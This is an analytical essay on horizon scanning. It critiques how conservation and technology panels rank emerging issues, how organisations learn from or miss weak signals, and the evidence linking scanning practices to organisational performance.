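Horizon-scanning panels often don't give each issue a separate probability. The conservation specialists who listed microplastics in 2009 have repeated their scan every year since. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes how the 17th edition worked.

1. Each of the 26 panellists submitted between two and five issues, ideally novel and largely unknown, that might affect conservation in the next five to ten years. They consulted an estimated 700 other people and produced 96 issues in total. The organisers removed six about current changes in funding and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 88.
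2. Working alone and in confidence, each panellist gave every issue a score from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and potential impact. The organisers converted each person's scores into ranks from 1 to 88.
3. The organisers drew up a shortlist from the top of the ranking. They replaced one issue that raised ethical concerns and one that an earlier scan had covered. They also identified three that more than 55 per cent of the panel had heard of. Panellists could argue for keeping a well-known or low-ranked issue, and one issue survived in this way. The shortlist had 35 issues.
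4. Each panellist looked into four or five issues that other people had submitted. In September 2025, 23 of the panellists met in person, with three more online, and discussed all 35.
5. At the end of each discussion, the panellists scored the issue again from 1 to 1,000. The organisers turned the scores into ranks and selected the 15 issues with the best median rank.

One of the 15 issues was the plastic cable that military drones leave behind in Ukraine, which can kill birds and other animals. Another was the spread of weight-loss drugs, because people who take them may eat less beef and so reduce the demand for pasture.

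This is a modified Delphi exercise, because the panellists score in private but argue face to face. In a strict Delphi exercise, they would remain anonymous throughout.

Scores in these scans also reflect both how well known an issue is and how likely it is to have substantial environmental effects. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues (2014) give a score of 1,000 to an issue that is poorly known and likely to have such effects. A score of 1 means that the issue is either well known, or poorly known and unlikely to have such effects. A well-known environmental disaster would therefore score 1. The panel may also list an issue that will probably never become prominent, if its effects could be substantial.

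The final list is a poor guide to where conservation money should go, because it leaves out problems that are already well known. The 2026 panel, for example, excluded cuts to science and conservation funding because they were already happening and widely discussed, although these cuts may well do more damage in the next few years than several of the issues on the list. A planner needs to consider the list alongside the problems the organisation already knows about.

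### Fatigue, order and dominant voices

Panellists who have to score 88 issues may pay less attention to the last twenty. If they all read the issues in the same order, the same twenty will be affected each time. The 2026 scan therefore randomly assigned each panellist one of three lists, each in a different order. This spreads the effect of fatigue over more issues, though it does not reduce the fatigue itself.

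During discussion, people may defer to a senior colleague or to whoever speaks first. In the 2014 conservation scan, the person who had suggested an issue could not be among the first three to discuss it. In *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Seymour, Tolley and colleagues, 2026), the 14 panellists did not know who had proposed each issue. The organisers assigned two "cynics" to each issue without telling the others who they were, and an on-screen countdown limited each discussion to ten minutes. They also departed from usual Delphi practice by withholding the first-round rankings from the group, so that these would not influence the second round.

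These precautions are sensible and take little effort, but none of the three teams compared panels with and without them, so it is hard to say how much they change the final list.

The wording of an issue can also affect its score. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) points out that a broad issue usually scores higher than a specific one because it includes many smaller issues. "Regulation of bioengineering" would score well for this reason, but it is already familiar and too vague to guide decisions. The organisers therefore sent panellists one topic written at five levels of detail and asked for issues at about the third. In this example, research that could be used for both good and harm was too broad, a single symposium about it was too narrow, and changes in the rules for one type of experiment were about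 right.

### Turning many scores into one ranking

Panellists use a scale from 1 to 1,000 in different ways. A generous panellist might give most issues between 600 and 900, while a strict one rarely goes above 400. Averaging the scores would also give more influence to panellists who spread theirs widely. Converting each panellist's scores to ranks solves both problems but discards the distances between scores, so an issue that a panellist considers far better than all the others ends up only one place above the second.

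Wintle and colleagues used standardised scores, or Z scores, in the biological engineering scan. They took each score, subtracted that panellist's average and divided the result by the panellist's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. A score of 900 from a panellist with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 200 becomes 2, as does a score of 400 from a panellist with an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 50. This method preserves the relative distances between a panellist's scores, but one extreme score can have a large effect on an issue's average.

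Morrison, Alix and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators*, used best–worst scaling instead of asking panellists for numbers. Panellists saw six issues at a time and picked the highest and lowest for novelty and for impact. Software turned these choices into scores, with a low score meaning high priority, and the organisers then multiplied each issue's two scores.

When scores are multiplied, the direction of the scale can change the ranking. Suppose that scores run from 1 to 9 and that 1 is best. An issue with the best possible impact and the worst possible novelty gets 1 × 9 = 9, and beats an issue that is average on both, with 5 × 5 = 25. If 9 is best instead, the products are the same but the average issue wins. Multiplying scores where low is good therefore favours issues that do very well on one criterion, even if they do badly on the other.

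This may be why climate change, more intensive land use and the loss of varied landscapes ranked high in the pollinator scan. The organisers removed all three because the panel agreed that they were well known. That was right for a search for new issues, but it means the published list does not come from the calculated rankings alone. The other scans included similar adjustments. For example, the biological engineering panel voted to replace "brain–machine interfaces" because they fell outside its subject.

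The table compares the five scans. The starting numbers are from before the organisers merged duplicates, except in the biological engineering scan, which reported only the number after merging.

| Scan | Panellists | Issues at the start | Shortlist | Final list | Basis of the final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global conservation, 2014 | 20 | 81 | 43 | 15 | Mean rank |
| Biological engineering, 2017 | 27 | 70 | 34 | 20 | Mean Z score |
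| Global conservation, 2026 | 26 | 96 | 35 | 15 | Median rank |
| South African conservation, 2026 | 14 | 51 | 25 | 10 | Sum of ranks |
| European pollinators, 2026 | 18 | 97 | 36 | 10 | Novelty score × impact score |

### What a single score leaves out

Combining panellists' rankings into a single figure can hide serious disagreement. Suppose five panellists rank one issue 1st, 1st, 1st, 30th and 30th, and another 8th, 9th, 10th, 11th and 12th. The 2026 conservation scan used median rank, which would put the first issue far ahead, at 1 against 10. The 2014 scan used mean rank, which would put it behind, at 12.6 against 10. A reader given only the median or the mean would not see that two of the five panellists thought the first issue hardly worth discussing, perhaps because they knew something the others did not.

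Wintle and colleagues measured agreement across their panel with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the panellists' rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. W is a single figure for the whole set of issues, and a planner would learn more from the spread of scores for each issue.

The score also leaves out timing. A probability means little without a period, since a 35 per cent chance over ten years is only about 4 per cent a year if the risk is constant. Two issues with the same score may need different responses if one is two years away and the other fifteen. Wintle and colleagues dealt with this by sorting their final 20 issues into those most relevant within five years, in five to ten years, and later. They admit that "relevance" is a fuzzy measure, but a planner can use even a rough grouping to decide what to look at first.

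An organisation also needs to know whether it can do anything about an issue. Ashley and Morrison (1997), in *Anticipatory Management*, recommend that a steering committee of senior staff rate each issue on its probability, its impact, and whether the organisation can or should influence it. The third criterion is useful as long as the committee does not drop every issue the organisation cannot influence. A university cannot prevent a recession, for example, but it can build up its reserves.

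Seymour and colleagues' panel also rated each of the ten South African issues on how far society agreed about it and how certain the science was. Only one seemed likely to be resolved by better science alone, and the other nine would also need social, economic and political work. A conservation agency could reasonably use these ratings, but not the ranks, to decide whether to hire a scientist or a negotiator.

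Issues can also affect one another. Garnett, Lickorish and colleagues (2016), in *Integrating horizon scanning and strategic risk prioritisation*, give the example of Toronto's plan to plant more trees to replace those that a hotter climate would kill. The plan did not account for storms, which a hotter climate would also make more damaging to trees.

Morrison and Held recommend a cross-impact matrix for finding such links. The planners judge how each event, if it happened, would change the probability of every other event. A computer can then simulate events at random according to their probabilities and trace the consequences, and the planners turn a few of the results into scenarios. The drawback is that the matrix requires many judgements. The 13 events from the Virginia meeting would need 156, and a shortlist of 35 issues would need 1,190.

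### Joining scanning to formal risk prioritisation

Garnett and colleagues tried to deal with several of these problems in one system. Between 2011 and 2014 they scanned on behalf of a group of British government bodies led by the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra). In their experience, officials had little confidence in scanning because much of the information came from blogs, company websites and other sources that do not count as evidence in government. They therefore checked the evidence before ranking the issues.

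The team searched more than 600 online sources under 13 headings, such as energy supply and consumer attitudes, and recorded the source, date and type of evidence for every item. Experts then judged whether each possible change was plausible using a "weight of evidence" approach, which means considering how far different kinds of information together support or undermine a claim. Issues that seemed implausible stayed in the database so that they could be reconsidered in later scans.

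A Delphi panel scored the plausible issues for probability and impact, discussed the range of scores, and repeated the process until it reached some consensus on their importance. Each issue also received a time horizon of one to three years, three to ten years, or more than ten. In an online survey, policy makers and other participants marked pairs of issues they thought were strongly connected, and the team combined these into broader themes. For example, open online courses and experiments with a four-day week both joined a theme on the changing nature of work. Linking pairs takes much less effort than a cross-impact matrix, but it does not show which issue affects the other or by how much.

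Over three years, more than 250 people from 20 organisations took part. The team used the results in later studies of British food supply to 2035 and of water management in England and Wales to 2050. Garnett and colleagues do not compare decisions made with and without the system, so its effect on policy remains uncertain. They also report that bringing in more experts did not make the findings seem more certain, and that complaints about bias or poor representation sometimes discredited a workshop's results.

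The rule for unresolved issues is the least convincing part of the system. If the panel could not agree on a highly uncertain issue after repeated rounds, the issue went back into the database instead of moving forward. An early sign of a major change could easily be that uncertain and divisive. Garnett and colleagues recognised this danger and asked policy staff to check that nothing important had been dismissed in the ranking for lack of evidence. That check depends on staff recognising the importance of an issue that a panel of experts could not agree about. A simpler safeguard would be to send decision makers a short separate list of the issues that divided the panel, with the reasons on each side.

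## How do organisations learn from scanning, and why do they still miss signals?

Decision makers who receive a ranked list of issues still have to agree on what it means and act on it. *Toward a Model of Organizations as Interpretation Systems* (Daft and Weick, 1984) describes scanning, or collecting data, as the first of three stages. In the second, interpretation, managers discuss the data until they share an understanding of what is happening. In the third, learning, the organisation acts on that understanding and sees what happens. The results provide new data, so the process can start again.

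By this definition, a university whose planners read about CD-ROM courses and discuss them does not learn until it runs a trial course and sees how many students enrol. In everyday speech, the reading alone would count as learning, but the stricter definition is useful because an organisation can collect and discuss information for years without changing what it does.

Daft and Weick also assume that a small group of senior managers interprets information for the whole organisation. Many people may notice a change, but it affects the organisation's plans only after these managers have heard about it and made sense of it.

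### From Aguilar's four types to four modes

Aguilar's four types of scanning differ in how deliberately a manager looks for information. A manager at a clothing company who hears gossip about a rival over dinner, with no purpose in mind, is doing undirected viewing. Reading the weekly sales report with particular attention to coats is conditioned viewing, because the manager is alert to a subject but does not go looking for information about it. Phoning a few shop buyers to ask how coats are selling is informal search, and commissioning a survey with a plan and a budget is formal search.

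Daft and Weick applied the two kinds of viewing to whole organisations. They asked whether an organisation's managers believe they can analyse the environment, so that careful measurement will lead them to a correct answer. They also asked whether the organisation intrudes into the environment, by paying for searches or trying things out, or accepts whatever information arrives.

They explain the first question with the game of twenty questions. Normally, one person tries to guess a word the other players have chosen. In a version suggested by the physicist John Wheeler, the other players secretly choose no word. Each player answers yes or no freely, as long as some word still fits all the answers so far. The guesser arrives at "clouds", but different questions would have led to a different word. A company that launches a new kind of product may be in the same position, because it helps to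 create the demand it is trying to discover.

Managers' beliefs about whether their environment can be analysed depend partly on their experience. At one company that Aguilar studied, sales followed the demand for petroleum, which depended on population growth, car sales and petrol consumption. The managers could forecast accurately and treated their environment as analysable. At a similar company in another industry, statistical trends were unrelated to sales, and managers relied more on judgement. Daft and Weick expect more intrusion from organisations that are young, face a hostile environment or depend heavily on outsiders.

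The two questions give four modes. Choo later described in more detail how people in each mode seek information, make sense of it and reach decisions. The table uses Choo's name "searching" for the mode that Daft and Weick called "discovering".

| Mode | Beliefs and approach | Information sought | Interpretation | Decisions | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected viewing | Not analysable, passive | Whatever comes through personal contacts | Many rounds of discussion, with few rules | A coalition forms around one interpretation, or a strong leader chooses | Reacting when a signal becomes strong enough |
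| Conditioned viewing | Analysable, passive | Routine reports on a few familiar issues | Established beliefs and many rules, with little discussion | Standard procedures | Using existing knowledge to decide what to watch |
| Enacting | Not analysable, active | Feedback on the organisation's own experiments | Trying something and seeing whether it works | Trial and error in small steps | Learning by doing |
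| Searching | Analysable, active | Broad and detailed data, often from surveys | Systematic analysis by specialists | Comparison of alternatives, often with figures | Gathering facts, then adjusting actions |

Daft and Weick illustrate the difference with how companies deal with their shareholders. In undirected viewing, managers pick up shareholders' opinions from chance conversations at the annual meeting. In conditioned viewing, they count the votes and send out the dividends. A searching company surveys its shareholders, while an enacting company tries to change their minds by sending them material.

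Two English clothing companies in similar industries used different modes of scanning. One routinely recorded economic conditions, past sales and weather forecasts, and used them to predict sales and schedule production, which is conditioned viewing. Managers at the other used undirected viewing. They talked to a few store buyers, salesmen and informants in other companies, and visited some shops to see what seemed to be selling. Undirected viewing costs almost nothing but leaves a company open to surprise.

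Conditioned viewing can also leave a company open to surprise, because its routines direct attention to what mattered in the past. Choo gives the example of computer disk drives. Several generations of manufacturers listened closely to their largest customers, who rejected certain new technologies. Those technologies then appealed to new customers, and new market segments grew up around them. The example fits conditioned viewing only in part, since listening closely to customers takes more effort than a passive company would usually make. The routine part was the choice of whom to listen to, which suggests that a company can search hard and still miss a change if it always consults the same sources.

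Motorola, Choo's example of searching, set up one of the first corporate intelligence systems in the United States in the 1980s and hired Jan Herring, a professional intelligence officer, to design it. A central office kept the database and led company-wide analysis, while the operating divisions gathered intelligence for their own needs. The office invested heavily in following Japanese technology, buying technical literature, learning the language and building long-term relationships with Japanese researchers. Its staff recommended courses of action. A committee of all the group vice presidents and heads of headquarters functions set the office's priorities, so the people with the power to act were involved from the start. Choo describes how Motorola organised the system but not which decisions it changed.

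Daft and Weick illustrate enacting with the Polaroid camera, the kind of product that a company develops because it thinks it can sell it, without first assessing demand. Internet companies similarly gave away browsers and search engines to test new products. Such experiments can produce information that reading could not, though they cost more and may fail.

The modes are less distinct than they look in the table. Choo, for example, expects searching organisations to make decisions by designing and revising solutions, a process that Daft and Weick had reserved for enacting organisations. An organisation may also use several modes at once, as when a specialist team searches while senior managers rely on informal conversations with friends.

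### A learning cycle

In 2006, the business researchers George Day and Paul Schoemaker published a model that treats scanning as one of five stages of learning. Bengston describes the stages, and the example of a face-scrub maker that comes across the first paper on microplastics can illustrate them.

1. **Scoping.** The company decides how widely to look. If it looks only at cosmetics, it will not see the paper.
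2. **Scanning.** It searches widely in unfamiliar fields and in more depth in familiar ones. A scanner finds the paper.
3. **Interpreting.** Managers form hypotheses about what the paper means. The beads might prove harmless, or regulators might ban them.
4. **Probing or acting.** The company can watch and wait, which suits low stakes or high uncertainty. If inaction could be costly, it can take a small step to learn more, such as testing a scrub made with ground fruit stones. If several signals agree, it can commit itself and replace the beads.
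5. **Adjusting.** The company looks at what followed and corrects its understanding of its environment.

In the last stage, managers should question the beliefs behind a decision as well as correct the decision itself. If customers like the new scrub and regulators begin to ask about plastic, the managers should question their belief that marine science has nothing to do with cosmetics. That belief determined how widely they looked, so changing it improves the next scan.

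In the scanning system that Gordon and Glenn designed, managers respond to the scanners' findings so that the scanners learn to supply more relevant information. This feedback is sensible, but on its own it could make an organisation less likely to notice change. Scanners who hear that managers had no use for an odd item will probably send fewer odd items. An organisation therefore needs to correct its managers' beliefs as well as its scanners' choices.

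Correcting beliefs is difficult when the signals are weak. An issue may take fifteen years to develop, by which time the managers who interpreted it have probably left. The organisation also gets most of its feedback on the signals it acted on. Unless someone records the ones it dismissed, nobody can later check whether the reasons for dismissing them were good.

### Does scanning cause learning?

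Two case studies of educational organisations, both summarised by Choo, found other kinds of benefit. In 1987, Murphy concluded that scanning helped the Georgia Center for Continuing Education respond to outside change. Staff in different roles also communicated more and became more involved in decisions. In 1989, Ptaszynski studied the introduction of scanning at another educational organisation and reported better communication, a stronger shared vision, better planning and more attention to the future. The largest effect was that people met regularly to discuss planning, because scanning gave them a structured reason to do so. The organisation then developed several strategic options for coping with change.

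These findings are plausible, and they would be a good reason to scan even if the scans found nothing remarkable. But each study covered a single organisation, so neither could separate the effect of the scan from that of the meetings. Regular discussions about the budget might have improved communication just as much. More discussion is also not yet learning in Daft and Weick's sense, although developing new options is a step towards it.

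The four modes began as theory. Daft and Weick called their predictions "tentative hypotheses" and accepted that a model both simple and general would not be very accurate. Isabella and Waddock (1988), in *A Preliminary Empirical Test of Daft and Weick's Typology of Organizations*, tested some of them in a banking game. They studied 355 bankers in 64 teams, each running a simulated bank for four rounds of decisions. Every team took over an identical bank in the same national economy and competed locally with seven others. Afterwards, the players rated how understandable the environment had been and how actively their team had approached it. Isabella and Waddock used these ratings to sort the teams into the four modes.

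The results gave the model limited support. As predicted, passive teams that found the environment hard to understand needed more rounds of discussion to reach agreement. They also used internal and impersonal sources, such as financial records, less than teams that thought they could analyse the environment. But contrary to the prediction, they used coalition building and "what if" discussions less too. The main method of reaching decisions matched the model in 15 of the 63 teams that could be classified, which is no better than random guessing among the four methods.

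Active teams that thought the environment analysable had the best financial results, but this does not show that their beliefs helped them. The bankers playing the game gave their ratings after the last round of decisions, when they had already seen the results of earlier rounds. Those who had done well may have concluded from their results that the environment made sense. Isabella and Waddock measured how teams discussed and performed, but did not measure whether they learned.

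To measure learning more directly, managers could write down what they expect an action to achieve, compare this with the result, and repeat the exercise to see whether their expectations become more accurate. If similar departments did this with and without a scan, the difference would show how much scanning had contributed. Neither the case studies nor the banking game included a test like this. There is reasonable evidence that scanning can get people to talk about the future, but the claim that it causes organisations to learn still rests mainly on theory.

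### Three filters

The theory of how organisations miss signals is older than the theory of how they learn from them. *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (Ilmola and Kuusi, 2006) describes three filters that Ansoff identified between a change in the environment and a manager's response to it.

The surveillance filter is the set of methods an organisation uses to collect information. The mentality filter is the set of beliefs managers use to judge that information. The power filter operates when a change threatens the position of influential managers, who may then ignore or delay the news. In a disk-drive company, for example, a survey of large customers might leave out the small firms that want a new type of drive. If a salesman reported their interest anyway, the sales director might dismiss the new drives as toys. If the director took them seriously, the head of the division that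 made the old drives might ask for another six months of study.

Most practical advice about scanning deals with the surveillance filter. Wider reading, larger networks of scanners and checklists such as STEEP help an organisation collect signals it would otherwise miss. They help much less when a manager rejects a signal that someone has already collected.

One way round the power filter is to work in secret. Ilmola and Kuusi describe research on new technologies which suggests that a few enthusiasts often keep an idea alive without their managers' full knowledge, a practice called bootlegging. When opinion in the field later changes, it changes quickly, and the companies that tolerated the enthusiasts are in the strongest position. Bootlegging may save a good idea, but it is of little use for planning, because planners cannot take account of work hidden from them.

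Ilmola and Kuusi also tried to observe the filters in a global energy company that was looking for new ways to grow in spring 2004. Employees anonymously reported recent changes they had noticed in the business environment. The system then sent each person 40 of these reports, chosen at random, to assess for relevance to the company's future. The researchers compared four group processes by the "width" of what got through the filters, meaning the variety of subjects, and its "depth", meaning the detail of the supporting arguments. They expected an open question to increase width and several rounds of argument to increase depth. They expected discussion to increase depth but reduce width, because people who talk to one another tend to settle on a common view.

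They concluded that an organisation's aims and its method of scanning strongly affect which signals get through. This is plausible, although the variety of a set of signals does not show whether it includes the important ones. The expected effect of discussion is a problem for organisations that value scanning mainly because it gets people talking, since the conversation that helps managers agree on what a signal means may also remove signals that fit nobody's view. A sensible precaution is to have people assess signals alone before discussing them, as the conservation panels do.

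### Beliefs, scope and volume

Managers can notice a signal and still misread it. Bengston attributes some of these errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A manager who is sure that customers care only about price will notice the surveys that support this belief and find fault with the others. More scanning may not help, because it can also turn up more reports that support the manager's view.

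Beliefs also influence the scope of a scan before collection begins. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online publication, reports two examples from Day and Schoemaker. Shell ran into serious trouble when it tried to sink its Brent Spar platform in the North Sea, because it had not looked for information about the values and beliefs of its environmentalist opponents. Monsanto missed early signs that mad cow disease, among other things, was making Europeans more sensitive about food, and it could not control the opposition to its genetically modified products.

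Outsiders can't easily tell which filter failed in these cases. Shell may have had no way of collecting opinions about the sea, or its managers may have thought such opinions irrelevant to an engineering decision. Both examples come from companies that got into trouble. Other companies have presumably ignored similar signs of public unease without consequences, but people rarely write case studies about them. The two examples show that ignoring such signs can harm a company, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

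Public bodies can restrict their scope in a similar way. Könnölä, Salo and colleagues (2012), in *Facing the future*, point out that scans tend to follow established fields, the sponsor's mandate and the expected use of the results. They describe a scan for the European Commission's policy advisers in which reviewers extracted 370 issues from 129 published reports. About 270 outside experts then took part in an online survey to rate a slightly longer list of 381 issues for relevance, novelty and probability.

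To avoid losing unusual issues, the organisers looked for high average ratings and also ran separate analyses for rare events and for issues whose ratings varied widely. An issue that most experts dismissed could still attract attention if a few rated it highly. But the surveillance filter was fairly narrow from the start. The six subject areas developed from the structure of earlier work for the same advisers, and the reviewers looked mainly at reports from international organisations and business. An issue missing from those reports could enter the scan only if an expert added it.

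A wider scope also brings in more information than managers can absorb, so MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times* recommends that leaders use guiding questions to direct attention to the most pressing matters. This saves time, but the leaders' existing beliefs then determine what everyone else looks for. At least one question should probably be about something the leaders think is unimportant.

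A change is harder to interpret when the people who notice it are distant from those who can act on it. *Building Hyper-Awareness*, a study of 139 trial projects at a large German mobility company, starts from the view that sense making is the weakest part of the process. The reasons it gives include bias, poor integration of information, and the distance between chief executives and front-line workers.

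A full-time scanning unit can also be too far from the people who interpret its findings. If Daft and Weick are right that a small group at the top does the interpreting, a unit outside that group can do excellent work and still have no influence. Motorola's committee of vice presidents was one way to prevent this. A regular place on the agenda of an existing management meeting would require fewer resources.

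### Horizon scanning in the British government

British government scanning shows how these problems can occur together. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers* (Heo and Seo, 2021) compares Britain's experience with that of the Netherlands, Finland and South Korea. The British government has run a Foresight Programme since 1994. In 2005 it added a Horizon Scanning Centre, which looked 10 to 15 years ahead across all public policy and was supposed to coordinate departments' own scanning.

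Heo and Seo give several reasons why the results had little effect. One is that the scans relied on robust evidence, partly because the centre belonged to the government's science office. This made the findings more respectable but left less room for questions nobody had yet asked. Relying on such evidence amounts to a strict mentality filter, because an early sign of change can rarely meet the standard of proof that a well-designed study can.

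Departments also worked separately, which duplicated effort and made it hard to bring in outside information and expertise. The reports were often long and poorly presented. Ministers and senior officials had little time for findings that might not affect anything for up to 50 years, and could easily ignore them. This last problem does not fit neatly into any of Ansoff's three filters. A minister may agree fully with a report and have nothing to lose from the change it describes, but still put it aside because other work is more urgent.

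The government tried to improve its horizon scanning, which Sir Jon Day reviewed in 2013. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* still cites his review for its definition of the term. Under that definition, horizon scanning looks "beyond the Parliamentary term", the period ministers have least reason to think about. Day's advice to write short reports and find champions among senior decision makers was therefore sensible, because it dealt with getting the findings used. In March 2014, the government merged the Cabinet Office's scanning secretariat with the Horizon Scanning Centre.

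The joint programme has ended, according to the Government Office for Science's *Foresight projects* page, which keeps its papers in an archive. The wider Foresight Programme is still running, so Heo and Seo go too far when they write that British scanning seems to have disappeared with little trace since 2012. They themselves date the joint team to 2014. In June the Foresight Programme published the Government Office for Science's *Supporting stronger more resilient UK supply chains* (2026), which it worked on with several departments. According to the Government Office for Science's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* page, the office also trains civil servants, from new entrants to senior leaders, and there is a network for public servants interested in the subject.

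It is harder to say whether the government has become better at acting on what it finds. Heo and Seo quote an assessment that it had "no comprehensive understanding across government as a whole" of future risks. They also report that critics said during the COVID-19 pandemic that the government had long neglected warnings from horizon scanning. If that criticism is fair, scanning had produced the warnings and the government failed to act on them, so a wider search would not have helped.

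Finland has organised this later stage differently. The prime minister's office produces a report on the future once each electoral period, and a permanent parliamentary committee reviews it. A year after a report is approved, the committee also evaluates how well the preparation worked. The findings therefore have readers whose job is to respond to them, whereas British scanners often had no such readers. Heo and Seo regard Finland as a model for other countries and attribute its success to people's willingness to accept and understand the value of foresight. But they relied on documents, expert opinion and their own experience, and did not measure whether Finland misses fewer signals than Britain.

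## Do organisations that scan perform better?

Researchers have studied the link between scanning and performance more often in companies than in governments, probably because profits are easier to measure than good policy. In most of these studies, the organisations that scanned more also performed better. Few of the studies could show which came first, though, and a profitable company may scan more because it can afford to.

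### What the older studies compared

Miller and Friesen (1977), in *Strategy-Making in Context*, looked for recurring types of company instead of testing one factor at a time. According to Choo, they sorted 81 detailed business case studies into six successful types and four failing ones. A factor called "intelligence-rationality" accounted for more than half of the variation, and every successful type scored higher on it than every failing type.

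However, scanning was only one of eight components of this factor. The others included controls, communication and experience of the industry, and a company strong in those would probably do well with or without scanning. Also, a case-study writer who knows that a company failed may be more inclined to describe its intelligence gathering as poor.

In 1984, Newgren and colleagues isolated scanning more clearly by comparing 28 American corporations that scanned with 22 that did not. From 1975 to 1980, the scanning firms had consistently higher ratios of share price to earnings, adjusted for industry. This ratio is the amount investors will pay for each dollar of profit, so it reflects their hopes for a company as well as its results. It can rise even when profits fall, if the share price falls proportionally less.

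Dollinger's 1984 study of 82 small firms counted their contacts with outsiders such as customers, competitors and government officials. Firms with more contacts had better financial results. But a firm with more customers naturally has more contact with them, so success could easily have produced the contacts.

Daft, Sormunen and Parks interviewed the chief executives of 50 manufacturers about six parts of their environment, including customers, technology and regulation (*Chief executive scanning, environmental characteristics, and company performance*, 1988). When these seemed uncertain, chief executives of high-performing companies scanned more often and more broadly than those of low-performing ones. According to Choo, performance meant return on assets (profit as a share of what the company owns). The result concerns how executives responded to uncertainty, so it does not show that more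 scanning is better in all conditions.

Subramanian led two larger studies in the 1990s. The first, of companies in the US Fortune 500, found that firms with advanced systems for monitoring outside events were more profitable and grew faster. The second, *The Scanning Of Task Environments In Hospitals*, sorted hospitals into four groups by their scanning practices and found that the group with the most advanced practices performed best. According to Choo, the second study covered more than 600 American hospitals and measured performance by occupancy and spending per bed. The hospitals in the top group were good at both obtaining information and using it in planning. Scanning may not explain their better performance, however, since a hospital in a growing city could have full beds because of its location and a planning office because of its income.

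### A link that depends on the comparison

*Strategy, Environmental Scanning, and Their Effect Upon Firm Performance* (West, 1988) shows that the answer can depend on how researchers compare firms. West asked executives of 65 American foodservice companies how often they received 20 kinds of information and how much each kind interested them, then compared only the best and worst quarters of the companies by performance. The best performers scanned significantly more when West ranked companies by return on sales, and also by return on assets after excluding a few extreme cases. The difference was not significant when West ranked them by growth in sales per restaurant.

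The link largely disappeared when West started with how much companies scanned rather than how well they performed. Heavy scanners were not reliably high performers. In tests that included the middle half of companies and accounted for each company's strategy, scanning had no statistically significant effect on any of the three measures. Comparing only the extremes tends to make a relationship look stronger than it is across the whole range, which may explain part of the difference.

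West concluded that scanning must be necessary for high performance, though not sufficient. That would mean no company that scanned little could perform well, which West's comparison of group averages cannot show. The study also measured scanning after the performance it was supposed to explain, since the profits were from 1982 to 1986 and West sent out the questionnaires from November 1987. West did warn against inferring cause, and suggested that the high scanners might simply be aggressive firms that looked for opportunities and took them.

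Other studies found little or no link. Zhang, Majid and Foo (2011), in *The Contribution of Environmental Scanning to Organizational Performance*, list three of them alongside the positive results:

- Brush (1992) found few strong correlations between performance and how new manufacturing ventures gathered market information.
- Sawyerr and colleagues (2000) studied 47 small and medium-sized Nigerian manufacturers, and found that the frequency of scanning did not appear to affect financial performance.
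- Beal (2000) found that in small manufacturing firms, the frequency of scanning had no effect on how well a firm's strategy fitted its environment.

All three studies looked at small or new firms, whereas Subramanian studied very large companies and hospitals. Scanning may help large organisations more, or they may have the money both to scan and to perform well. Dollinger's results for small firms don't fit either explanation neatly.

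Sawyerr and colleagues suspected that they had missed a link because firms reported their own results. Beal suggested that differences in industry and size had hidden one. These are real problems, but they also affect studies that found a link. Zhang and colleagues point out that some of these studies relied on managers' opinions of their own organisation's performance. One example is *Competitive Strategy, Environmental Scanning and Performance* (Kumar, Subramanian and Strandholm, 2001), which found that scanning affected how strongly strategy was related to performance in health care. A manager who is proud of an organisation may rate both its scanning and its results generously, which would create a correlation even if scanning did not improve performance.

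Most of the studies also measured how much information managers collected, not what they did with it. A company whose managers read widely but never acted on what they learned would therefore score highly. Counting such companies as good scanners would tend to hide any real benefit of scanning, so the weak results do not prove that it is useless.

### Following firms for seven years

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, assessed firms' practices in 2008 and their performance in 2015, which is the right order for testing whether practices affect performance. They studied corporate foresight as a whole, which includes scanning, interpreting the findings and trying out responses.

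The researchers invited 467 European multinationals with annual revenues above €100 million. Of these, 135 took part, but 52 gave incomplete or inconsistent answers, which left 83. The researchers could find 2015 profit data for 70 firms. Only 42 of those were listed on a stock exchange, so the results on market value cover only the listed firms.

The researchers did not expect every firm to benefit from more foresight, so they compared what each firm did with what its surroundings seemed to require. They did this in three steps:

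1. **Need.** A manager answered four questions about the complexity of the firm's environment, such as whether it had many competitors, and six about its volatility, such as how well people could forecast technological change. The researchers averaged each set on a scale from 1 to 5 and converted the average to one of four levels. The higher of the two levels became the firm's need, because either complexity or volatility could be enough to require foresight.
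2. **Maturity.** The manager answered 35 questions about the firm's practices, divided into perceiving change, prospecting (working out what it means and what to do) and probing (trying out responses). The researchers again converted averages to levels, but here they used the lowest of the three, on the principle that a chain is as strong as its weakest link.
3. **Preparedness.** The researchers subtracted nothing and weighted nothing. They simply checked whether maturity matched need, exceeded it or fell short.

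Suppose a firm averages 1.8 for complexity and 3.5 for volatility. These convert to levels 1 and 3, so its need is 3. It averages 4.2 for perceiving, 3.1 for prospecting and 2.9 for probing, which convert to levels 4, 3 and 2. Its maturity is therefore 2, one level below its need. If the manager had marked one of the twelve probing questions a point higher, the probing average would have reached 3 and the firm would have counted as fully prepared.

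The table lists the four possible results, using the researchers' names for them, and each group's average profitability in 2015 before interest, tax and depreciation.

| Group | Maturity compared with need | Average profitability |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Equal | 16% |
| Neurotic | Higher | About 10% |
| Vulnerable | One level lower | About 10% |
| In danger | Two or more levels lower | About 9% |

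Average profitability across the whole sample was 12 per cent, so vigilant firms were a third more profitable. Their market value grew by an average of 75 per cent between 2008 and 2015, compared with 25 per cent for the whole sample. They also made up 63 per cent of the "outperformers", the firms in the top fifth of their industry by profitability, but 24 per cent of the bottom fifth.

### How strong are these results?

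Rohrbeck and Kum used no conventional significance tests and instead treated any difference of more than 15 percentage points as significant, a threshold too low for groups this small. If the ten vigilant outperformers they describe were 63 per cent of the vigilant group, that group contained 16 firms. Two groups of 16 would differ by 15 points or more over a third of the time by chance alone. The 39-point gap between the top and bottom groups is much harder to attribute to chance.

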